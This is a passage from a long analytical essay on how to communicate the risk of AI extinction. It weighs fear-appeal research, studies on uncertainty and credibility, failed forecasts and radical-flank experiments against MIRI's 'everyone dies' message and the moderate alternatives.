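This evidence is only suggestive. Engagious does not report how many people took part, their dial scores or who paid for the work. It also changed more than one thing between rounds. The August script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanises them. The firm was looking for a case for safety rules, and it says the opposing script contained "a wide variety of weak arguments". A stronger opposing script might have reduced the effect.

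The July groups supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation". Moderates may therefore be able to win support for their rules without persuading anyone about extinction. The results help MIRI less, because nobody asked the groups about a halt. However, some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

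### Coming last

The LessWrong post's author finds many of the warnings unnerving and wants campaigners to start with what people already care about, but does not tell them to stop talking about extinction. The Engagious groups fit that advice because they heard about jobs before catastrophe, though Andrew Ng has criticised this kind of message testing. A campaigner who uses this order is not being candid if she hides her main worry until she has won people over, which is what Soares objects to. She can avoid this by saying early on that jobs are one of her concerns and extinction is the largest.

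A warning about extinction can rank last with the general public and still strongly move a minority. Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of mortal danger moved people already working on AI safety, and suggest that such people are unusual. A group can recruit a hundred full-time organisers from such people, but not a million voters. Researchers could learn more by reporting, alongside the average score, how many people rank extinction first and what those people go on to do.

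Lawmakers are a different audience. The post praises ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, who had a private briefing and could ask questions, whereas the Americans in the message test saw one short statement among four. Nobody has tested whether the parliamentarians would have responded better to a briefing about jobs. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public", and the group now works with online video creators to reach the public.

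The number of people who act also matters less if they want something other than rules on the most advanced AI. Suppose that the British index is proportional to the number of people who act, which the published ranking does not establish. Then for every 100 people who act because of environmental harms, 14 act because of extinction. If all 14 ask for rules on the most advanced AI, the environmental theme produces more pressure for those rules only if more than 14 of the 100 also come to ask for them. For jobs, which scored 58, more than 24 per cent of the people who act would have to do so.

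Trippenbach and colleagues think public anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and liability for developers, all of which could later apply to more dangerous systems. But they warn that legislators might stop at age limits and parental controls. The LessWrong post argues that narrow harms can lead to broad rules, citing Britain's Online Safety Act, but calls the overlap with rules for advanced AI the least proven part of the argument.

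## Research on fear and hopelessness

Psychologists and communication researchers have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly warnings about cigarettes, infections and car crashes. They have run far more experiments on these messages than anyone has on AI warnings. Their work is directly relevant to MacAskill's worry that people who hear "everyone dies" will decide nothing can be done.

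### Two responses to a threat

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to get people to take a recommended step against it. Kim Witte, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) to explain why some fear appeals fail. In this model, a listener judges a message in two stages.

A person who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to her (susceptibility). If the harm seems minor or unlikely, she stops there and does nothing. For example, in 1988 the American government said that 80 million households should test for radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and causes lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they thought the gas was not very dangerous or that their own homes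 were safe.

If the threat worries a listener, she considers whether the recommended step would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message doesn't tell her, she relies on what she already believes. If she thinks she can avert the harm, she acts to reduce the danger, for instance by putting on sunscreen. If not, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the speaker is manipulating her, a reaction known as reactance. The larger the threat, the more strongly she reacts in either case.

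Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes a "critical point" at which people's sense of threat begins to outweigh their belief that they can do something about it. A listener who thinks she can do a little becomes more willing to act as the threat grows, until it seems insurmountable and she gives up. Making a warning scarier can therefore help up to a point and then do harm.

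The table applies the model to AI, with invented scores from 0 to 10 for a listener who believes what she hears.

| Message | Threat | Efficacy | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence might kill everyone, so ask your representative to support licensing." | 5 | 6 | Moderate willingness to act |
| "Superintelligence will kill everyone." | 9 | 2 | Strong avoidance, denial or anger at the speaker |
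| "Superintelligence will kill everyone, so ask your representative to support a treaty against building it." | 9 | 4 | Still mostly defensive |
| The same, with good evidence that such treaties work and that many lawmakers support this one | 9 | 10 | Strong willingness to act |

The listener also has to believe in the remedy she is offered. A treaty banning superintelligence has high response efficacy, since superintelligence can't kill anyone if nobody builds it, but she may doubt that rival governments would sign or that her letter would make any difference. She can easily imagine her representative voting for licensing, but if she is convinced that everyone will die, licensing looks too weak. Moderates therefore have a reason to avoid the unhedged message even if it doesn't harm their reputation.

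If she finds the message absurd, the threat score falls to near zero and she does nothing, as most people did about radon.

The model fits politics less well than it fits sunscreen use. Witte lists nuclear accidents among the hazards that people dread and feel unable to control. She suggests that people who live next to a reactor may cope by ignoring it, denying that an accident could happen or joining "angry protests", which she classes as reactance. But protesting is one of the few things a resident can do about a reactor. A campaigner would call such a protest a success, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's British trial.

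Another problem is the model's assumption that the threat is real. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, researchers on fear appeals noticed as early as 1953 that frightened people may turn against the speaker and reject her arguments. Someone who calls Yudkowsky a doomer may be doing this, or he may have considered the argument and found it weak. A campaigner who assumes that every critic is in denial will not learn which explanation is correct.

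Witte discusses nuclear accidents, a hazard that individuals can't remove. After Chernobyl, European governments reassured people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll of people living near two French nuclear sites, only 11 per cent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. Another 43 per cent wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radioactivity. If people feel the same way about AI, campaigners should spend more time explaining what a treaty or licensing agency would do.

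### What the experiments found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The researchers measured how far the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour toward what it recommended.

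The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had received the frightening message would be closer to its advice about 58 per cent of the time (50 per cent would mean no effect). Fear appeals usually work, but their effect is modest.

Several of the detailed results matter for AI:

- Messages that included an efficacy statement, assuring people that the recommended step would work or that they could take it, had an average effect of 0.43. Messages without one had an effect of 0.21.
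- Messages that asked for a single act, such as getting vaccinated, had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that asked for a repeated habit.
- In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better or worse than moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, well within the range of chance).
- No type of message, behaviour or audience that the researchers examined produced a reliable backfire.

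These results count against the most pessimistic reading of Witte's model. If people became defensive whenever a message frightened them without offering a remedy, the average effect without an efficacy statement should have been negative, but it was 0.21. However, people may already know the remedy that a message leaves out. Smokers, for example, know they could quit. Hardly anyone who hears that superintelligence will kill everyone has such a remedy in mind, so these experiments may not show how people react when they believe nothing can be done.

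The finding of no backfire also describes only the average. Results varied widely between samples, and some showed strong effects in the opposite direction. Among 52 smokers in a 1966 experiment, the effect was −1.57, more than five times the size of the average effect. Such an extreme result in a small group could easily be due to chance, but a campaigner can't assume that her own audience will respond like the average one.

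Most of the evidence concerns personal health. Of the 248 samples, 202 received messages about health, and 145 consisted of university students. Only 13 dealt with the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 0.45. Deciding to floss is very different from supporting a treaty, because people who floss get the benefit themselves, while voters depend on millions of other people and several governments.

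A small experiment from 1965 suggests that people may respond differently to a danger everyone shares than to one that threatens their family. Participants heard about a threat to themselves, to their family or to the nation. The threat to the family had a large positive effect (0.84), the threat to the listener had a negative one (−0.52) and the threat to the nation had almost none (0.01). Each comparison included fewer than 30 people, so these figures are very uncertain.

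Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals change what people do. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals were more persuasive than weak ones, and that combining strong fear with high efficacy changed behaviour the most. They also found that fear could produce avoidance and reactance. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents maintain that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

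Frightening messages can also backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Frightened parents may come to fear the vaccine instead of the disease. Similarly, someone frightened about AI might come to fear that a rival country will build it first.

### Gloomy messages about the climate

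Climate change is a closer comparison to AI than smoking is, because individuals can't solve it alone and the remedy is mostly political. In "Fear Won't Do It", O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) asked small groups of people in Britain about pictures of climate change. Dramatic pictures caught their attention and made the problem seem important, but tended to make them feel they could do little about it. Pictures connected with everyday life engaged them more. The study is often cited against alarming campaigns, but it was small and mostly about personal engagement, so it is weak evidence about support for laws.

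*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of 11 exercises or messages, or to a control group that read a literary passage. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Participants then said how strongly they believed in climate change, whether they supported policies such as higher carbon taxes and whether they would share a fact about climate and diet on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page they completed.

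The gloomy message increased sharing more than any other message, by 12.1 per cent compared with the control group, but it reduced the number of trees people earned. It had no clear benefit for policy support on average, and it reduced support among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, but not among those who already believed strongly in the problem.

The fall in tree planting is hard to interpret because the exercises that reduced it also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience by the time they reached the task. When the researchers adjusted for time, some exercises still reduced tree planting, while five others increased it. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that messages about terrible consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile, but they did not test this. Their explanation would fit Witte's model, since the threat was enormous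 and the available step was tiny.

The fall in policy support among doubters is more worrying for AI campaigners. Average belief in climate change was about 86 on a scale of 100, so doubters were a small part of the sample. In surveys cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, most people consider an AI catastrophe unlikely. If people who doubt the danger from AI react as climate doubters did, a frightening message could reduce support for AI regulation among a much larger part of the public. But climate change has divided political parties for decades, more clearly than AI has so far, and the climate doubters may have been reacting to a message they associated with their opponents.

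Other messages did increase support for climate policy. A message about how effective collective action can be worked best among people with moderate to high belief in climate change. Writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future had the largest effect, increasing support by 2.6 per cent. These gains are small, but they are in support for policy, which most studies of fear do not measure. The result for collective action suggests that efficacy matters in politics too.

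In a linked study, behavioural scientists were poor at forecasting these effects on American participants. They predicted changes in beliefs and policy support better than the public did, but nobody predicted the effects on tree planting better than a simple guess that nothing would work. Campaigners who are confident that "everyone dies" will inspire or paralyse people should probably be less confident.

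### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that MIRI's title makes people defend themselves against thoughts of death, so they expect most of the public to notice the title and then dismiss it. They base this on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. Under the theory, awareness of death causes anxiety, which people control by protecting their self-esteem and clinging to their existing view of the world.

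The theory distinguishes two defences. Immediately after a reminder of death, people argue it away ("that won't happen to me"). Later, when they are no longer thinking about it, they defend their values and their sense of worth. Trippenbach and colleagues' argument relies mainly on the immediate defence, although much of the best-known evidence concerns the later one.

That evidence is now in doubt. In a classic experiment, Americans who wrote about their own death showed a stronger preference for a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it than people who wrote about watching television did. Klein and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment for *Many Labs 4* in 17 laboratories, with about 1,550 people after exclusions. Some of the laboratories used a procedure developed with advice from the original researchers, but the effect did not appear with or without it. Defenders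 of the theory, including one of its founders, objected that the team had departed from its registered analysis plan. Even so, an effect that depends on such choices is a weak basis for advising campaigners.

Tannenbaum and colleagues provide a more direct test, because 89 of their 248 samples received messages that used the word "death". Terror management theory predicts that such messages will work better after a delay, once people's immediate defensive reaction has worn off. The table gives the average effect, with the number of samples in brackets.

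| When researchers measured the effect | Message mentioned death | Message did not mention death |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.16 (70) | 0.34 (124) |
| 1 to 14 days later | 0.79 (5) | 0.02 (18) |
| More than 14 days later | 0.35 (14) | 0.46 (13) |

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the data did not support the prediction, because the margins of error overlapped. The same-day results do differ in the direction Trippenbach and colleagues would expect, since messages that mentioned death had about half the effect of the others. The margins overlap only slightly, and the two averages differ by about 2.4 standard errors, which many researchers would take seriously. But the messages also differed in subject, and even those that mentioned death had a positive effect on the same day. The results are compatible with the idea that mentioning death weakens a message at first, but they don't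 show that people reject such messages.

Trippenbach and colleagues also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in moving public opinion, which fits poorly with their claim because the film showed mass death in detail. They explain that the danger did not seem abstract because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, but it implies that the problem with "everyone dies" is that extinction is unfamiliar, not that the message is about death. If so, campaigners could keep talking about extinction and make it easier to imagine.

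### A maximal threat with a distant remedy

Going by the research on fear, the unhedged extinction message should attract attention and get people talking, as the gloomy climate message did. Replacing "might" with "will" is less likely to add much, because very frightening health messages did no better than moderately frightening ones.

MIRI's defenders could reply that certainty makes people feel personally at risk. In the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined, messages that stressed both personal risk and severity had an average effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for those that stressed severity alone, though the margins of error overlapped. But a message can stress personal risk without being certain. One example told women that one in 14 of them would develop breast cancer and added, "You also run that risk!" It made the danger personal by addressing the listener directly, and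 a campaigner who thinks extinction is only possible can do the same.

Whether people act probably depends more on the remedy. MIRI's remedy, a treaty, is unusually hard to achieve because the major powers would have to agree to it. Witte's model predicts that people who accept the threat but think a treaty is impossible will avoid thinking about the threat. MIRI could make the treaty seem more achievable by explaining how governments would enforce it, naming politicians who already support action, and asking for one specific thing, such as a phone call to a representative. Moderates could do the same for licensing, which would be easier because legislatures regularly create agencies.

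Roniger's results on AI only partly fit this account, because her frightening article won the most support for a pause. But her readers just had to tick a box to support it, and she did not ask whether they thought a pause would ever happen.

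## Research on stated certainty and failed predictions

Nobody has tested "will" against "might" in claims about AI, but researchers have compared certain and uncertain claims about unemployment, cancer, the climate and sport. People usually trust a speaker who gives a range or a probability about as much as one who gives a single figure. They trust her less if she says only that she isn't sure. Confidence helps a speaker's credibility at first but hurts it once listeners learn that she was wrong.

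### Ranges, probabilities and vague doubts

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which 4,249 people read short texts containing a number, such as an official estimate that 1,484,000 people were unemployed in Britain. Some people saw only the number, some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others were also told that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

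The table shows how each addition changed people's answers compared with the bare number, in standard deviations, across all four experiments.

| What people judged | Number with a range | Number with a general statement of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number was | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| How far they trusted the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| How far they trusted the people behind it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

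People noticed the range and trusted the number slightly less, which is reasonable, but they trusted its producers as much as before. A general statement of uncertainty reduced trust in both the number and its producers more than the range did. In an experiment using a figure for migration to Britain, people hostile to immigration trusted the figure less, but adding uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. In a later test with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News story about unemployment, the range made no difference to trust.

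Single words such as "estimated" or "around" had almost no effect, because people did not take them as signs of uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment in which "may" and "possibly" made statements seem more complex but no less credible. This is the closest evidence on "might", and it suggests that a moderate loses little by using the word and that many listeners may not notice it.

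Kerr and colleagues tested claims about the present, as unemployment figures are, and claims about the future, as warnings of extinction are, during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Among 10,519 people in 12 countries, giving a range for the share of older patients who needed hospital care lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly affect trust in its source. A general statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and trust in its source by 0.12. In a second experiment, 2,309 British people read about deaths in the past week or a forecast for the next one. The forecast range was very wide, from 371 to 1,081 deaths a day, but it did not lower trust in the forecasters. However, the researchers cite another experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists in general less.

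*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Giving ranges or probabilities had positive effects or none on belief and credibility, while saying that more research was needed had mixed effects. Most of the negative effects came from telling people that experts disagreed, which never had a positive effect. The review's table shows a slight exception for ranges, which made the source seem more honest but less expert in one set of experiments on chemical hazards.

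Disagreement among experts is the kind of uncertainty that most often backfires, which is a problem for everyone who warns about AI, because researchers' estimates of extinction risk differ enormously and listeners will eventually hear about it. "Experts disagree, but some think AI could kill us all" opens with that disagreement. "I think the chance is between 10 and 50 per cent" is equally honest for someone who believes it, and expressing uncertainty as a range rarely backfires. A speaker who says 100 per cent makes the disagreement look larger, because anyone who says 20 per cent appears to contradict her.

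Sceptical listeners may respond best to numerical ranges. In two experiments with 1,833 people, participants trusted scientists more when climate projections included a 90 per cent interval, though in one experiment only those who doubted climate change showed this increase. In a separate test with a representative sample of 1,174 people, a range also increased trust, but the increase disappeared when the message added a statement about what scientists did not know.

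Scientists can gain trust by admitting the limits of their own research. Gustafson and Rice describe a 2008 experiment in which Jakob Jensen gave 601 students news stories about cancer research. Students whose stories mentioned the research's limitations found the scientists and journalists more trustworthy, and rated their expertise about the same. *Simplifying Science*, Jensen's 2007 dissertation, tested 910 students and found that trust was higher when the doubts came from the scientists responsible for the research than when they came from scientists who had no part in it. In a later experiment with 1,082 students, stories with caveats also left readers less fatalistic about cancer.

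These findings suggest that campaigners do better to raise doubts themselves than to leave them to critics. If a campaigner says everyone will die, other people will point out the uncertainty, and she will get no credit for candour. MIRI can't honestly claim doubts it doesn't have, but Soares has voiced some, as in his analogy of a falling bus that a tree might catch. He would probably gain by raising them before an interviewer does.

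### Confident people and certain claims

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated the effect of an adviser's confident manner from the effect of certain advice, in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They preferred confident advisers to advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not prefer certain advice. They were happy with a range, a probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another, and when they had to choose, they tended to pick the adviser whose advice was uncertain.

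Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception, in which participants disliked it when a seemingly confident adviser qualified the advice with "probably".

The two researchers then tested whether people follow uncertain advice as well as liking it. In a paper on advice that comes with a range, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) report 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted the results of basketball, baseball or American football games for a cash bonus. Participants made a guess, saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser, and usually chose whether to submit their own guess or the forecast. Some forecasts gave only a single number, such as 45 points in total, while others added that there was a 75 per cent chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people were at least slightly more likely to follow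 the forecast when it came with a range.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range shows people when their own guess is unreasonable. If so, a listener who assumes that the risk from AI is one in a million might learn more from "between 10 and 50 per cent" than from "everyone dies", which she can dismiss as a slogan.

The results support the commenter who told Soares that people could speak confidently about the danger without claiming certainty. "There is at least a one in five chance that this kills everyone, and no company has the right to take it" is a confident statement of an uncertain claim. The results give less support to "everyone dies", although they do not show that it fails. Sports fans already know that games are unpredictable, so a forecaster who admits it seems sensible, but many people have never thought about superintelligence and might take a wide range to mean that nobody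 knows anything. Picking a forecast for a small bonus is also much easier than writing to a legislator.

### When a confident speaker is wrong

In most of these experiments, participants judged advisers without learning whether they were right. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when listeners discover a mistake. Calibration is how well someone's certainty matches her accuracy, so a well-calibrated person who says she is 80 per cent sure is right about 80 per cent of the time.

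College students read testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an unconfident one. According to The Psychologist, they at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, which was unrelated to the accident, they found the unconfident witness more credible. The confident witness lost more credibility because she had shown that her confidence was a poor guide to her accuracy. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that credibility depends on whether a speaker had good reason for her belief.

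Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found that confidence helped accurate advisers, while confident advisers who were inaccurate received little credibility. But when information about accuracy was costly or unavailable, people followed confident advisers whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser seemed, the less interested people were in paying for the adviser's record.

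Nobody can check a claim about superintelligence yet, so for now an unhedged speaker should benefit from her confidence, and so should an executive who is equally confident that everything will be fine. Errors on side issues can reduce that benefit. Critics of Yudkowsky often point out that he expected a small group to write a program that improved itself, and paid too little attention to the large neural networks that companies have since built. This mistake is weak evidence about whether superintelligence would be lethal. But if people react to it as they did to the witnesses, he will lose more credibility than a speaker who had sounded less sure would have.

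### Forecasts that expire

Environmental campaigners have been predicting catastrophe for long enough that many of their predictions can be checked. In their 2021 paper *Apocalypse Now?*, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate-related apocalypse made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 of them had passed without the predicted disaster. About 43 per cent of the predictions included no mention of uncertainty. The predicted disaster was typically about 20 years away, in forecasts made both before 2000 and since.

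Rode and Fischbeck fear that such failures make people less willing to believe sound climate science. That is plausible, but a list of failed predictions cannot show how the public reacted to them. Most people have probably never heard of most of the 79 predictions, and public concern about the climate has persisted. But opponents can collect the failures and quote them together, as they can with any group that has issued many warnings.

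Weather warnings provide a cleaner test because they often fail and people must repeatedly decide whether to follow them. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. A computer program gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salting on nights that turned out not to freeze.

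There was some evidence that people followed the advice less when it produced more false alarms, but slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing did make a significant difference, and people who saw it followed the advice more and made better decisions. With a probability, people know in advance that some alarms will be false, so a warm night after a 40 per cent warning doesn't show that the warning was wrong. The AI case differs because the participants had many nights to learn how good the advice was, while humanity would not get a second chance if AI killed everyone.

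### How much trust to withdraw

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a failed forecast should cost. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is either reliable, so that his probabilities are accurate, or unreliable, so that they tell her nothing. In the second case, she relies on her own estimate. If *t* is the probability she gave to his being reliable, *p* the chance of disaster he announced for a certain date and *b* her own estimate, then after the date passes without a disaster her trust should be

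*t*(1 − *p*) / [*t*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)].

Suppose a listener starts with 50 per cent trust in a speaker and puts the chance of disaster by 2035 at 5 per cent. If the speaker said 99 per cent and no disaster happens by then, her trust should fall to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.475), or about 1 per cent. If he said 20 per cent, it should fall to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.475), or about 46 per cent. The table adds a listener who starts with more trust, and shows how a disaster that people survived would affect the speaker's reputation.

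| Speaker's forecast for 2035 | Trust before | Trust if nothing happens | Trust if a survivable disaster happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 1% | 95% |
| 20% | 50% | 46% | 80% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| 20% | 90% | 88% | 97% |

Someone who forecasts a hurricane with near certainty risks a large loss of standing for the chance of a large gain. Forecasting extinction by a given date carries the same risk with no chance of gain, because nobody would be alive to credit a correct forecast.

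When a prediction fails, the listener should trust the speaker less, but she may also come to distrust others who warned about AI. If she remembers only that "the AI people" said everyone would be dead by 2035, the person who gave it a 20 per cent chance will lose as much trust as the one who said 99. This risk of distrust by association gives moderates a reason to put their own numbers on record early.

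### A claim without a date

MIRI's central claim is less exposed to this kind of failure than it sounds, because it has no date and applies only if someone builds superintelligence. If nobody has built it by 2035, a reliable speaker and an unreliable one would both have expected people to be alive, so *p* and *b* are both close to zero and her trust should stay at 50 per cent. The same is true if governments enforce a halt, though anyone who forgets the condition will then mistake a successful warning for a false alarm.

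Soares's estimate of a more than 50 per cent chance of extinction within ten years is different because it has a date. If those ten years pass safely, the listener who started with 50 per cent trust in him should lower it to about 34 per cent or less. But she should be careful about which of his claims she doubts, since he could be badly wrong about how soon someone will build superintelligence and still right about how deadly it would be.

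The "everyone dies" claim gives no date, so it can't be proven wrong by a missed deadline, but this also exposes it to the charge that nothing could ever disprove it. Critics argue that a theory strong enough to predict human extinction with great confidence should also predict something checkable beforehand. They add that MIRI seems to have become more confident over the years, and that events could be the source of this confidence only if different events would have reduced it.

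Someone who would become more worried whether or not a certain development in AI occurred should already be more worried. Suppose she gives the theory an 80 per cent chance of being true and the development a 50 per cent chance of occurring. If seeing the development would raise her confidence in the theory to 90 per cent, then not seeing it must lower her confidence to 70 per cent, because the two have to average 80 (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70).

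Yudkowsky replies that endpoints are often easier to predict than the paths to them. Defenders of MIRI give two examples. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay. It has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within a minute, but its chance of lasting an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or roughly one in a billion billion. A person playing against the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can be sure that it will win.

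The reply is correct as a general point, and it answers anyone who thinks uncertainty about next year's AI models rules out knowing where they lead. But people are sure about the atom because physicists have watched vast numbers of atoms decay, and sure about Stockfish because it has played many games under fixed rules. Nobody has observed a superintelligence. Critics also note that climate scientists, who can't forecast the weather two months ahead but do forecast the climate of 2100, make forecasts for 2040 and 2070 that others can check sooner. These critics want MIRI to make earlier forecasts that others can check, too.

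Defenders also answer that people can become more confident by reasoning alone, as a mathematician does when she finds a proof. This is true, but a politician can't check such reasoning as easily as a forecast. Their other answer is that the opposite view can't be tested yet either. Until superintelligence exists, nobody can disprove the claim that it would be safe if built with present methods. The lack of a test therefore doesn't show that either view is false, but it is a reason for both sides to be less certain.

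MIRI could answer much of the criticism by publishing dated predictions about what should happen before superintelligence, such as how often AI systems will behave well in tests and badly outside them. One defender has predicted that researchers will continue to lack a clear theory of alignment, but many optimists would expect that too, so it would do little to show which view is right. More distinctive predictions would sometimes fail. A few failures at 70 per cent confidence would do little harm to MIRI's credibility, but a single failure at 99 per cent could make listeners doubt the main claim as well.

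## Experiments and panel surveys on radical flanks

A campaigner who loses credibility may still help her allies. The radical flank effect is the extent to which a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates. It is hard to measure from historical records because radicals sometimes turn to extreme methods when moderates are already gaining ground, which can make the radicals seem to have caused the gains. Researchers have therefore run experiments, mostly about climate and animal rights groups, and at least one survey that followed the same people through a real campaign.

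Extreme protest usually makes the protesters less popular. Some researchers have found that it also makes moderates slightly more popular, but others have found no such effect. In the studies where moderates gained, the radicals had used extreme tactics, whereas MIRI is radical in its claims and demands.

### Tactics and demands

The best-known test varied radicals' tactics and goals independently. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, recruited 1,116 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with an equal mix of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Everyone read about two animal rights groups. The first group, whose description varied at random, wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to eating animals and using animal products. Its members either held peaceful marches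 and teach-ins or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

A second experiment, with preregistered hypotheses, had 1,656 participants and used climate groups. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

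The table gives average support for the moderate group, depending on what people had read about the other one.

| The other group's demand and tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

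Radical tactics raised average support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Both increases are about 0.14 standard deviations, roughly half the average effect of a fear appeal. In the climate experiment, people also became more willing to attend the moderates' events or sign their petitions. Contrast seems to explain the gain, since people who read about stone-throwing rated the moderates' tactics as less radical, even when the description of the moderates was the same.

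Radical demands had no statistically significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. They made people identify more with the moderate group in the first experiment but not in the second.

MIRI belongs in the table's second row because its demand is radical but its methods are not. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that MIRI's demand makes moderates either more or less popular.

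The two experiments do not rule out a small benefit. In both, support for the moderates was slightly higher in the second row than in the first. If the groups of participants were equal in size, the combined difference is about 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from just below zero to 0.19. On a seven-point scale, people rated the radical tactics 3.3 points more radical than the moderate ones, but the radical demand only 2.3 points more radical than the moderate demand. A more startling demand might have had a clearer effect.

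Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public gives more weight to a group's tactics than to its demands because tactics are things the group has done, whereas groups word their demands to make a good impression. If so, most people may take little notice of whether a group demands a halt or a licence. But this is a guess about the general public, and a Washington official who hears both demands in one week is expected to notice the difference as part of the job.

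In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand cut support for the group that made it from 4.46 to 2.53, while radical tactics cut it from 3.94 to 2.99. The demand reduced the radicals' support about twice as much as the tactics did, and it didn't reliably increase support for the moderates. This weakens the case for demanding a halt only to help moderates.

Neither experiment varied what the radicals predicted. Both groups of climate activists wanted to stop global warming, and neither version of the first group claimed that everyone would otherwise die. A flat prediction of extinction is a radical claim, and nobody has tested whether hearing one changes how people see those who make milder predictions.

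MIRI's opponents may also treat its demand as a tactic. Some of the officials tlevin spoke to associated Yudkowsky with bombing data centres, although he had written about governments enforcing a treaty. An official who thinks he recommends violence by activists would be more like the people who read about the stone-throwers. Simpson and colleagues' results suggest she might then think better of a group that wants licensing, though tlevin had seen officials react both ways.

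### Contrast between policies

Defenders of the Overton window argument care more about whether people accept moderate policies than whether they like moderate groups. Six survey experiments on American politics, published in 2017, tested support for policies more directly. Some people saw only mainstream policies on an issue, and others also saw an extreme one. The extreme policy made the mainstream policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it, but did not noticeably change people's own positions on the issue.

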